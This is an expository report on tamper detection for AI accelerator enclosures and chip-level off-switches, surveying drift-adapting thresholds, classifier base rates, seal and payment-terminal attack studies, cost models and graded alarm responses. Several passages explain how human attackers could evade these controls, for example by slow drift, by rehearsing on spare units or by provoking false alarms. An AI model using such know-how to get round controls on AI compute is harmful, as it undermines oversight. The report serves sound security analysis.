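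*r*(*t*) = *r*(*t* − 1) + λ[*x*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − 1)].

When the reading changes suddenly, the reference lags behind it and the trigger fires. If the reading changes at a steady rate, the reference changes at the same rate and the gap between them stays constant. That gap is roughly the rate multiplied by the averaging time, which is the interval between readings divided by λ.

Averaging recent readings to set the reference can hide an attack on the capacitance cover. Suppose heat moves one of the cover's values by 1,500 points in ten minutes, or 2.5 points a second, and the trigger fires when a reading is 360 points from the reference. To avoid a false alarm, the averaging time has to be shorter than 360/2.5 = 144 seconds. But then the detector also accepts any other change slower than 2.5 points a second. If damage moved the value by 4,000 points over half an hour, the reference would adjust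 to the damaged enclosure and the alarm would never go off, although the same damage done in a second would set it off at once.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* suggests gradually renewing the reference to cope with ageing, but warns that the attacks this might allow need more study. A fixed limit on total change from the original reference, like the capacitance cover's limit on change since start-up, stops small changes from accumulating indefinitely, but an intrusion that stays within the limit can still go undetected.

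Predicting the drift from its cause is safer than adjusting to the drift as it happens. If a thermometer shows that the enclosure is 10 °C warmer, the detector can subtract the change that 10 °C normally produces. A slow intrusion then remains visible because the correction removes only the effect of temperature. Ageing is harder to correct for because no sensor measures it directly. Comparing a machine with others of the same age and workload might help, unless someone is altering all of them.

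A more sophisticated detector may not help much where the surroundings are noisy. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested how well several detectors found gradual drift in simulated systems. In a simulation of a two-legged walker, they gave false alarms 12 to 44% of the time with almost no drift present. After correction for these, the smallest detectable drift was about the same for every version of the detector, so the limit came from the walker's own variation. The study didn't test a physical enclosure, but a server with changing loads and fan speeds could well have the same problem.

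### What a learned classifier would need

Machine learning could help tell heat from drilling, since they leave different patterns across many readings, but the usual kind of classifier needs labelled examples of both. A manufacturer can collect as many benign examples as it likes, but it has hardly any from real intrusions. At one intrusion a year, the fleet of 100,000 would have only 100 in a century, and the detector would miss five of them.

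Staged attacks can fill part of the gap. A robot can insert the same needle thousands of times, as in the radio experiments, but a classifier trained on those readings learns to recognize that needle and may do badly on a different tool or material. An attack designed to imitate a benign event will not resemble the training examples.

Training on staged attacks also gives the classifier the wrong base rate. Suppose half of its training examples are attacks, and it assigns a new reading a 99% probability of being an attack. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. If the real prior odds are a million to one against an attack, the corrected probability is about one in 10,000. The owner has to make this correction before applying the cost rule.

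The alternative is to train only on benign readings and treat anything unusual as suspicious. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) used this approach to detect altered firmware from a device's power consumption. The detector was trained on 1,600 benign recordings, and another 400 were used to set its threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 93% of recordings from altered firmware, but only 53% of those with the subtlest alteration. All the recordings came from one device in one session, so the test did not cover the differences between devices in a fleet.

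The threshold in that test would also cause too many false alarms in a continuous monitor. At 20 readings a second, a 1% false alarm rate means a false alarm every five seconds on average. The test had 400 benign recordings, so the 1% threshold depends on the four highest scores.

Summary scores can hide this weakness. A common one, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. In *TERMon*, one measurement had an AUROC of 0.84 but detected only 2.8% of the abnormal inputs at a 1% false alarm rate. A better way to compare tamper detectors is by their detection rates at a false alarm rate the owner can accept.

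A detector that learns only what is normal also cannot tell whether an unfamiliar reading comes from an attack or a harmless change. A firmware update, a different coolant or a new training program can all produce unfamiliar readings. Axelsson warned designers against including any rule with even a remote chance of firing on benign activity, including activity that nobody has thought of yet. That standard is very hard to meet for a machine that will run unknown workloads for years.

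Learning is more promising for predicting benign readings. The detector could learn how its sensors respond to load, temperature and fan speed, subtract the expected response and apply an ordinary threshold to what remains. This needs no examples of intrusions. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues did something similar when they tuned their reflecting panel with the fan running and no needle in the case, looking for a pattern that made the readings fluctuate as little as possible. With a threshold set while the fan was off, the tuning cut false alarms with the fan on from 83% of undisturbed readings to 2.4%, and the detector missed 20% of insertions. The tuning reduced the overlap between the two curves, but a 2.4% false-alarm rate is still far too high for a trigger that erases keys.

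## Attackers who have studied the detector

A detection rate measured in a laboratory is an average over the disturbances the researchers tried. In their best result in the ten-day server test, the cheap radio chips missed the needle at only nine of 117 holes, but holes where detection was weak usually stayed that way. An intruder who knew those nine could use one of them every time, and the detection rate against that intruder would be close to zero.

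If a test uses disturbance *i* in a fraction *q*ᵢ of its trials, and the detector catches that disturbance with probability *d*ᵢ, the test measures the average detection rate, which is the sum of *q*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all disturbances. An informed intruder picks the disturbance with the smallest *d*ᵢ among those that reach the target. Thousands more random trials would measure the average more precisely but might never include the disturbance the intruder picks.

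### Avoiding the sensor or staying within its limits

An intruder may be able to avoid changing the quantity that a detector measures, for example by bypassing a wire loop or using the laser attack that Raspberry Pi's voltage detectors did not register. The designer then needs a sensor that measures a different quantity.

An intruder can also disturb the sensor less than ordinary events do. In the two-curve example, a threshold of 3.7 missed 39% of intrusions that shifted the reading by 4 standard deviations. If the intruder works more carefully and shifts it by only 2, the same threshold misses 96%.

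Someone who controls the room may even influence where the threshold is set. In Shaygan Tabar and colleagues' desktop PC, raising the threshold to allow for the fan made the detector miss about three times as many needle insertions. A dishonest buyer could therefore make the detector much less sensitive by creating as much noise as possible during set-up. An exporter could prevent this by setting the threshold at the factory, but a factory test might not reproduce the noise of a real data centre.

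### Two certified payment terminals

A detector can work as designed and still leave the valuable data unprotected. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two widely used British payment terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought two of each online for under $20 apiece, so they could take one apart and attack the other.

The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening, a mesh against drilling from behind, and contacts under the keypad panel. Both models protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well, but neither adequately protected the data line between the customer's card and the terminal. That line carried the card details and PIN unencrypted, which was enough to make a counterfeit magnetic-strip card. For a BBC programme, the researchers recorded a journalist's details on a terminal from a London shop without triggering its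 tamper detection.

They add that eavesdropping on this line would be hard for a terminal to detect, because a good probe hardly changes the signal. The same limit applies to the probe detectors described earlier. A probe with a tenth of the capacitance in that example would delay the signal by less than 2 picoseconds, which a small temperature change could hide.

Both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation, which required them to meet at least one of four conditions. Either defeating the terminal's tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or planting a PIN-stealing bug had to be detectable, take more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000. Drimer and colleagues found that neither terminal met any of the four.

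The researchers blamed the design process more than any single part. An industry insider told them that each module of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that the designers had no guidance on how their module fitted into the whole. The core specifications of the payment system ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 on testing. The researchers proposed a short public document listing the data that cross each security boundary and what protects them there. An accelerator enclosure would need a similar document, since power, network and management connections cross its boundary.

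The certificate did not help buyers find the problem. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) reports that the Ingenico's second certification was based on a secret report from an undisclosed laboratory. The body responsible refused to withdraw the certification, and both models stayed in service.

Later examinations of other terminals found less serious weaknesses. Tierney (2018), in *Tamper proofing review*, was fairly satisfied with the tamper detection in an inexpensive iZettle terminal. On the Worldline Yomani XR, a researcher found an unprotected maintenance connection outside the area covered by the tamper sensors, but daily.dev notes that a separate secure processor handled the payments. Hackaday describes a similar connection outside the protected area of a SumUp terminal. It did not expose the payment keys, though it might have let someone change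 the amount shown to the customer. In both cases, keeping the keys on a separate processor limited the damage.

### Seals that fooled their inspectors

A tamper-indicating seal has an easier task than an electronic detector because it only has to show a later inspector that someone opened the container. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) summarizes 15 years of attacks on such seals by a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could open and reseal it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without the usual inspection detecting it.

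It defeated all 244 seals it studied in detail, using 393 different attacks. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal, by one practised person with simple tools.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise it | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |

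The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) adds that 19% of the seals played a role in nuclear safeguards.

The evidence that these attacks would fool a real inspector is uneven. The team tested only 7% of them in rigorous blind trials with the seals' users or inspectors, and another 7% more informally. For 22%, the team demonstrated the attack and the users agreed it would work. For another 30%, a description alone convinced them. The team judged the remaining 34% from its own experience. A separate test suggests that the team was not greatly exaggerating. At a 2006 symposium, 71 tamper-detection experts inspected packaging for tampering after a student had attacked it with simple methods, and they did no better than chance.

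The result held as the sample grew. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, had earlier reported defeating all 94 seals they studied. Appel's *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, a case study of New Jersey, provides independent evidence. On Freedom to Tinker, Appel recalls needing about a day of thought and experiment to defeat every type of seal the state had used on its machines from 2004 to 2008.

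These results matter most for AI enclosures that only leave evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but think that nobody could easily do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. At 43 seconds each, one person could open and reseal 10,000 typical seals from the Los Alamos study in about 120 hours, so with seals like these, the cameras would have to provide most of the protection.

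Johnston's team built prototypes of better seals, which store a secret when someone closes them and erase it when someone opens them. An intruder then has no mark to hide and cannot forge the erased secret. A PUF enclosure works on much the same principle. However, Johnston and Warner list false alarms and "sneaking past the sensors" among the unsolved problems of such designs. For ordinary seals, 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, often a change in how people installed or inspected the seal.

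### Rehearsing on spare units

The seal attacks were quick partly because the team had practised them. Johnston and Garcia write in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a good assessment needs dozens or even hundreds of samples, but their sponsors often supplied only one and wanted it back undamaged. Real attackers rarely face that restriction, because most seal manufacturers give samples away.

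A well-funded attacker could afford to buy accelerators to practise on. At an assumed $30,000 each, 100 chips would cost $3 million. Petrie takes the main threat to be a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, so the practice chips would use 0.3% of that budget.

An attacker learns more from spare units when the units are alike. Suppose a detector misses a needle at 9 of 117 positions. If those positions are the same in every unit, an attacker who finds them on a sample can use them on the target with near certainty. If they vary unpredictably, the attacker learns only that about 8% of positions are weak, which is also the chance of success on a new unit. The chance of getting into ten units in a row is then less than one in 100 billion.

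Random manufacturing variation may not provide this protection. The capacitance covers described earlier each produce a different key, but the electrodes are in the same places on every cover, so an attacker can still learn where to drill by practising on other covers. IBM's 4765 module is better here because its mesh pattern varies from device to device.

Chips are harder to vary because a factory prints the same circuit layout on every chip of a given design, so a map of one chip applies to all of them. Petrie suggests using several layouts for the security blocks within a chip. This gives an attacker more to learn, but what they learn still applies to other chips of that design. Secrets stored after manufacture can differ between chips, as can PUF measurements.

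### Causing false alarms on purpose

An intruder can also cause false alarms until people stop trusting the detector. Johnston and Garcia describe burglars who shake a bank's windows at night to set off the alarm. The police hurry over the first time. After five nights, they come slowly or not at all, or the bank has switched off the alarm, and the burglars go in.

In a data centre, repeated false alarms would pressure staff to raise the threshold. In the two-curve example, raising it from 3 to 4 roughly triples the number of missed intrusions, but the change would look like a successful repair because the alarms would become rarer.

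Repeated false alarms don't change how an automatic trigger responds, but people can still reconfigure or replace it after losing enough chips. A thief in someone else's data centre loses nothing when those chips die, but a dishonest owner has to pay for each one, so provoking false alarms is cheap for an owner only if each alarm does little damage. One safeguard is to forbid raising the threshold until someone outside the repair team has found the cause of the alarms.

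Laboratory tests seldom cover false-alarm attacks. Johnston and Garcia explain that these attacks are hard to reproduce because they depend on rare events and on how people react to them.

### What it means that nobody has published a break

Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 modules, none of which has been publicly broken. This is a much better record than that of payment terminals or seals. *Tamper Resistance* says that the best modules used by banks and governments withstand every known type of physical attack. It also describes a huge gap between levels 3 and 4, and says that experts can often break level 3 devices easily. The failures of a $20 terminal are therefore weak evidence about a level 4 module.

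But an absence of published breaks is informative only if capable people have tried and would have published a success. Suppose there is an even chance that a module has a physical weakness, and that one public research team would have a 30% chance of finding and publishing it. If the team reports nothing, the probability of a weakness falls to

(0.5 × 0.7)/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%.

It falls to 14% after five such teams have worked independently. A state that found a weakness would probably keep it secret, so the lack of reports from states hardly changes the estimate.

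Researchers also have less reason to attack the hardware when the software is easier to break. *Tamper Resistance* says the known attacks on high-end modules exploited flaws in their logic. In 2019, for example, researchers found a software flaw in a Gemalto module that let them install their own firmware and extract all its secrets. The lack of known physical attacks may therefore mean that the physical defences are excellent, or only that attackers have not needed to test them.

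Johnston and Garcia go further and say an assessment that finds no problems has "zero value". That is a fair warning about a short test paid for by the manufacturer, but it is too strong for a long attempt by a capable team, like the five years of work on the IBM 4758. They also point out that such testing has no clear end, because nobody can tell whether the best attack is still undiscovered.

### One key or ten thousand chips

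One proposal would make AI chips less dependent on an enclosure by putting the rule-checker on the same chip as the accelerator. Separate chips need protection against an intruder disconnecting them, but on a shared chip the intruder has to alter circuits inside the silicon without breaking the accelerator. Petrie's thousands of scattered off-switches are a developed version of this idea.

How much a detector adds to such a chip depends on how many chips the attacker needs. Attackers can sacrifice a few to learn how the detector works, so it hardly matters if those chips detect the intrusion and destroy themselves. But training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which must still run for weeks after the attack. A method that needs days of skilled work on each chip, or ruins most of them, would be of little use. Petrie therefore sets the goal of preventing unauthorized use of 10,000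 chips or more.

A simple cost model can test both arguments. Let *F* be the cost of developing the attack, including sacrificed chips. Each later attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *r*, and each failure destroys a chip worth *v*. Getting *N* working chips then costs about

*F* + *N*[*c* + (1 − *r*)*v*]/*r*.

The table assumes that development costs $20 million, an attempt costs $1,000 and a chip is worth $30,000.

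| Success rate per attempt | Cost of one chip | Cost of 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $20.0 million | $64 million |
| 50% | $20.0 million | $340 million |
| 10% | $20.3 million | $2.8 billion |

A detector that stops nine attempts in ten makes attacking 10,000 chips too expensive even for Petrie's billion-dollar project, but it adds about 1% to the cost of attacking one chip. The reply about scale therefore works well for limits on computation, but it does not help against someone who needs a single key.

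Failed attempts can also expose an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Even an attacker who succeeds 90% of the time would destroy about 1,100 chips while getting 10,000 working ones. About the same number would fail permanently among 10,000 chips in five years of ordinary use, given the failure rates assumed for the sealed rack and assuming a quarter of GPU faults are permanent.

Scattering the checks should make each chip much more expensive to alter. The usual tool for editing a finished chip is a focused ion beam, which removes and deposits material at a scale of nanometres. *Tamper Resistance* says these machines rent for about $100 an hour. If disabling one security block took an hour, disabling 5,000 of 10,000 blocks would take seven months of machine time and cost $500,000 per chip. Even if each edit had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip undamaged, fewer than 1% of chips would survive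 all 5,000 edits.

If one edit disabled the whole mechanism, the same machine could finish a chip in an hour for $100. The design's security therefore depends largely on whether the blocks share a weakness. Petrie lists several possible shared weaknesses, including a flaw in the cryptography, a back door in the design, and a route through the chip that no block controls, and recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography. Another drawback, according to Ansari, is that the blocks lie exposed across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them. An enclosure around a single rule-checker is easier to harden, but it creates a single point of failure.

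A designer can reduce the value of a stolen key by giving every device a different one. *Tamper Resistance* notes that pay-television cards often shared one secret key, so breaking one card let pirates make many counterfeits, whereas breaking a bank card gave access to only one account. Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip, only a public key for checking licences. A thief who obtained the matching private key, which is kept elsewhere, could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

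Some secrets, such as a model's weights, must be the same on every machine that uses them. Petrie and Aarne identify a similar problem with disabling an accelerator by destroying the PUF key that decrypts its firmware. An attacker who obtained one decrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it to revive every chip of that type.

### Secret designs and open ones

Makers of secure hardware usually keep their designs secret. Petrie and Aarne think this is because physical security favours the attacker more than cryptography does. In the cost model, secrecy raises *F*, since the attacker has to work out the design before attacking it, but adds little to the cost of attacking each later chip.

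Studying the detector may add only a modest cost to an attack. *Tamper Resistance* reports that Chinese firms charge about 30 cents per logic gate to reverse-engineer a chip, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard. At that price, reverse-engineering one of Petrie's security blocks, which has about 9,000 gates, would cost $2,700. The real price would be higher because an advanced AI chip has much finer features than a smartcard, but a state could afford even 100 times as much. Smartcard makers relied partly on obscurity until about 1995, when demand for pirated satellite television gave capable people a reason to attack the cards.

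Secrecy is a bigger problem between rival states, because neither can trust an enclosure that only the other understands. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the rule-checker's design to be open, so that each side can look for back doors and scan randomly chosen chips to see if they match the published design. If 1% of chips have been altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% have been altered, the chance falls to 26%. So sampling is better at detecting a scheme that alters thousands of chips to free them than one that alters a few to leak a key.

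An open design can still contain secrets that differ between devices. The factory could publish how it generates its mesh patterns but give each enclosure a random one. Unlike keeping the general design secret, this would limit what an attacker learns from spare units. But it would make inspection harder, because an inspector could no longer compare every enclosure with the same drawing. The inspector would have to check that the factory chose each pattern at random and that nobody kept a copy.

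## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

How many false alarms an owner can put up with depends mainly on what the device does when the trigger fires.

Suppose an accelerator costs $30,000 and earns $3 an hour, and its owner will accept losing at most $300 per chip each year to false alarms. The table lists five responses, ordered from easiest to hardest to undo, with an assumed cost for each. The last column shows how often a single reading would catch an intrusion that shifts the sensor's output by 6 standard deviations. It assumes 20 readings a second with independent, normally distributed noise, which makes detection look easier than it would be with real noise.

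| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Tolerable false alarms per chip | Intrusions caught by one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | 1 cent | 30,000 a year | 98% |
| Pause work for ten minutes | 50 cents | 600 a year | 89% |
| Withhold attestation until an inspection | $150 | 2 a year | 58% |
| Erase the keys | $600 | 1 every two years | 49% |
| Disable the chip permanently | $30,000 | 1 a century | 26% |

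The sensor is the same in every row, but it catches nearly four times as many intrusions when an alarm only adds a line to a log as when an alarm destroys the chip.

The cost of pausing a chip depends on how the owner uses it. If 16,000 accelerators are training a model in sync, pausing one stalls the rest, and a ten-minute pause costs $8,000 instead of 50 cents. The owner could then tolerate only one false alarm per chip every 27 years.

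### What each response protects

A log entry protects only the evidence, and it should reach another machine within seconds, before an intruder can cut the cable or alter the record. Thales' *Tamper Events*, the manual for a bank-style security module, describes warnings for mildly abnormal temperature or voltage that clear automatically when conditions improve. After a more serious event, the module resets its hardware and can't report the cause until someone reboots it. The usual status command shows only the latest event, so a harmless alarm could hide an earlier event from staff who don't run the separate tool that lists them all.

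A pause stops a chip from exceeding a computing limit and keeps new secrets off its wires, but keys already in memory stay there. The pause has to take effect within milliseconds to protect weights in use, but it can usually wait for minutes when enforcing a computing limit. The Thales module halts when someone opens the chassis or removes the card, and by default a security officer has to clear the alarm before work resumes. Owners can also set the module to erase its contents when these events occur. Only a missing or empty battery always erases them.

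Petrie suggests a similar response for chips with embedded off-switches. Each security block holds an allowance of computation, and a glitch detector could reset that allowance to zero. After a false alarm, the owner would then lose only the time it takes to get a new licence.

Withholding attestation protects people who have not yet trusted the chip with anything, but not secrets already inside it. It has to happen before the chip next requests a key or a customer's data, which may be minutes or hours away. Apple has a comparable rule for new AI servers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server and activates its tamper switch. Staff check the server again when it arrives, with an outside observer monitoring the process, and the server gets a certificate only after that check. Users' devices do not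 send data to a server without one. An operator could revoke the certificate after an alarm and repeat the check.

Erasing the keys protects secrets the device already holds, but only if it finishes before an intruder can read them, which may mean within milliseconds. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, an alarm erases the secrets on both the accelerator and the rule-checking processor. These include the key that signs attestations, so the chip cannot attest again until someone gives it a new key.

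After an alarm, Entrust's modules erase their unprotected secrets, stop working and flash a coded light. Staff who find a harmless cause may then restart the module if company policy allows. If they can't explain the alarm, Entrust tells them to destroy the module or send it back for destruction.

Permanently disabling a chip protects rules about how it may be used in future. The chip has to be disabled before an intruder can remove the mechanism that enforces those rules. Removing it could take seconds or weeks, depending on the design.

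### The regular "all OK" signal

An intruder can suppress an ordinary alarm by destroying the circuit that sends it. Petrie and Aarne propose an "all OK" signal that avoids this because the device reports regularly while nothing is wrong. To stop an intruder from replaying old messages, a server could send a new random number each time for the device to sign. If the reply doesn't arrive, staff investigate. A failed sensor, a flat battery, a loose cable and a drill can all stop the reply, but the first step is the same for each, so staff don't have to guess the cause remotely.

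Existing products treat a missing signal as a warning. When one Entrust module loses its battery, it erases its secrets only after mains power returns, and it never erases them if its security processor is too badly damaged to start. Entrust therefore tells customers to destroy any such module that doesn't flash the right code. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* describes a system that restarts itself after five minutes without contact with its security module, to erase the sensitive data it has cached.

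The signal also causes false alarms. At one signal a minute, 100,000 accelerators send 144 million a day. If the network loses one in a million, staff must investigate 144 missed signals every day. Waiting for three missed signals in a row would remove nearly all of these false alarms if losses are independent, but a broken network switch would still cut off many machines at once. Waiting would also give an intruder about three minutes, far longer than it may take to read a key.

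A more basic gap is that a missing signal does not stop the chip. Nvidia already has a related check-in system, intended to catch smuggling. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, and will check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but someone who has already diverted a chip may not care that it has missed a check-in.

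Petrie points out that an "off" command can't reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The embedded off-switches therefore stop the chip unless it keeps receiving new licences. The licences would last for days so that a network failure doesn't halt honest owners. If an owner disconnected 10,000 chips just after they received a week's allowance, the chips could still do 70,000 chip-days of work, or about 8% of Meta's Llama 3 training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions a firmware update every three months as another condition for continued use. If that were the only deadline, the same chips could do 900,000 chip-days of work, slightly more than the whole run.

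A thief would get less out of a week's licence than a dishonest owner would. The allowance in Petrie's design resets to zero when the chip loses power, so unplugging a chip to carry it away erases whatever was left.

### Disabling a chip for good

Permanent disablement is optional in the flexHEG proposal. Petrie and Aarne discuss permanently changing tiny memory elements throughout the chip, which requires a new chip design, or overloading the chip with voltage, a method that a manufacturer could add to existing hardware. They also discuss the nanothermite suggested in the 2024 memo, which they call more experimental.

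The response circuit would be self-contained so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This would protect the owner from hackers and hostile governments, but it would probably also prevent a supervisor from cancelling the response when a repair goes wrong.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the write-up of a BSides Las Vegas talk, argues that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasing keys. It reports eight attempts to destroy a GPU with explosives, each using a different arrangement, and only some destroyed the chip. A single success is weak evidence that an arrangement is reliable, because one that works only half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing one test.

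The experimenters set off every test deliberately, so the results cover only the response, not the detector. They do not show how often a sensor would fire by mistake or whether it would fire soon enough. BSides Las Vegas lists permits, staff training, shipping rules, containment and disposal among the issues to resolve before anyone could use such a device.

The danger to people is greatest during repairs, when false alarms are more likely and a technician may have both hands in the machine. If one in ten of the 100 false alarms a year in the fleet of 100,000 accelerators happened during a repair, ten technicians a year would be next to a device as it destroyed itself. A device that failed to go off would also be a hazard, especially to whoever disposed of it. Electrical disablement avoids most of this danger, although it still destroys the chip.

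Liability would be hard to settle after a false alarm. The owner might blame the enclosure's maker for a bad sensor, the maker might blame the owner for a dripping hose, and the exporter might suspect an attack. Physical destruction could also ruin the evidence, so the device should send its sensor readings elsewhere before triggering it. The parties would have to agree by contract in advance who pays when nobody can find the cause.

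The harm can also extend beyond the price of the chip. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely and notes that its products run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. A self-contained detector in a data centre differs from a remote switch, but a hospital that rents computing there could still lose a service it needs.

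### A leak during a coolant repair

A single incident can illustrate the difference between a one-step and a graded response. Suppose four accelerators share a sealed tray with a capacitance-sensing mesh, and the detector averages ten readings, which takes 0.4 seconds. While a technician replaces a hose just outside the enclosure, coolant drips onto the mesh. One value jumps by 700 points, well past the limit of 360, and drilling could produce the same jump.

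| Time | One-step trigger | Graded trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | Erases the keys and disables all four chips | Logs the reading, pauses the tray and withholds attestation |
| 2 minutes | Staff find a dead tray | A guard checks the cameras and goes to the rack |
| 10 minutes | Staff order four new chips | The guard finds a leak and lets work resume, or erases the keys |

If the cause is a leak, the one-step trigger costs $120,000, while the graded trigger loses ten minutes of work. But if the cause is a drill, the graded trigger gives the intruder 600 seconds to read the keys from memory instead of 0.4. Pausing is therefore a poor first step for a tray that holds valuable keys.

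Erasing the keys at once and delaying only the permanent step would be better. A false alarm then costs $2,400 for the tray, at the assumed $600 per chip. The intruder has no extra time to read a key but still has ten minutes to attack the disabling circuit.

Suppose 1,000 apparent repairs produce this reading and one of them is really an intrusion. Disabling the chips immediately every time would destroy 3,996 good ones, worth about $120 million. Erasing the keys and waiting would cost about $2.4 million. By the cost rule, disabling the chips immediately is worth it only if the ten-minute delay would cause more than about $117 million of harm in the one real case. Four unlicensed chips could hardly cause that much harm, but an attack method that worked on every tray might.

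The ten minutes also depend on someone trustworthy being in the building. If the exporter's inspector takes a day to arrive, a dishonest buyer has a day alone with the enclosure. A deadline would limit this. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* gives technicians one hour to fit a new fan tray when the mains power is off before a tamper alarm can trigger. An accelerator could likewise disable itself if nobody with authority cleared an alarm in time, although the owner would then lose good chips if the inspector was late.

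### Guards, cameras and surprise inspections

Another approach relies less on the automatic trigger and more on people around the machine. In the online comment *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, Cale imagines keeping the GPUs in something like a military base. Someone could still break in and take them, but Cale assumes that the thief would need months to put them to use, which would give other states time to react. The enclosure would then only have to slow an intruder down, so it wouldn't need to be flawless from the start, and technicians could open it for maintenance. This approach depends on the guards noticing a break-in and the parties being willing to take serious action in response.

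Cameras help because their errors have different causes from a mesh's errors. Suppose they show someone at the machine in 99% of intrusions but only 5% of false alarms. In the fleet described earlier, where fewer than 1% of alarms were real, an alarm with someone in view would have a 16% chance of being real. With nobody in view, the chance would be about one in 10,000. Someone is always in view during a repair, so the cameras would have to show what the technician was doing.

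An outsider also needs a reason to trust the cameras. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation by individual chips, tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access, and verifiable controls on who enters. Much of this technology already exists, but Aarne says agreements about it would need precise standards.

Even with good cameras, two rival states may disagree about what an alarm means. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya argues that a technical mismatch does not by itself show whether someone cheated or the equipment malfunctioned. Detection won't deter a cheater who can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the other side treats every malfunction as cheating.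 Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false positives beforehand and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice. Cankaya leaves the details of that procedure open and asks arms control experts for help.

It also treats physical monitoring as essential for the foreseeable future, because full protection against a highly capable attacker is unlikely soon. Guards and cameras would record who enters and which devices they touch, and inspectors would check seals on random samples. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect flexHEG to need active oversight after deployment, and consider physical defences much harder to verify formally than software.

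These measures vary greatly in cost. In its study of secret data leaks, MIRI estimates that the materials for its example defences would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or at most about 0.5% of the racks' price, not counting guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden changes could destroy $40 million of hardware. Those ten racks would have a 65% chance of including an altered one if 10% of all racks had been altered, but under 10% if only 1% had. MIRI is also unsure whether a teardown would find the best-hidden hardware.

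Ansari argues for tamper evidence modelled on nuclear inspection by distinguishing three kinds of attacker. Against companies and well-funded criminals, protection only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance. States can defeat the protection on individual chips, but editing thousands of them one by one would be impractical, so Ansari thinks it is enough if their attacks leave evidence. Inspection is also ready to use now, unlike most of the hardware in the survey, but it is labour-intensive and not continuous.

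Inspection works less well for secrets, because a thief can finish long before anyone arrives. MIRI's defences are meant to limit hidden communication to a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, but sending a 256-bit decryption key would take a twentieth of a second. If the thief already had an encrypted copy of the weights, an inspection the next morning would only confirm the loss. Even at a well-guarded site, the device therefore has to erase the key itself.

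Inspection also fails when a state openly breaks the agreement and refuses to let inspectors in. The other parties could stop issuing licences, so chips with working off-switches would halt within days. But the state could then take as long as it liked to remove the off-switches. An enclosure meant to prevent that would have to keep working without outside power or maintenance.
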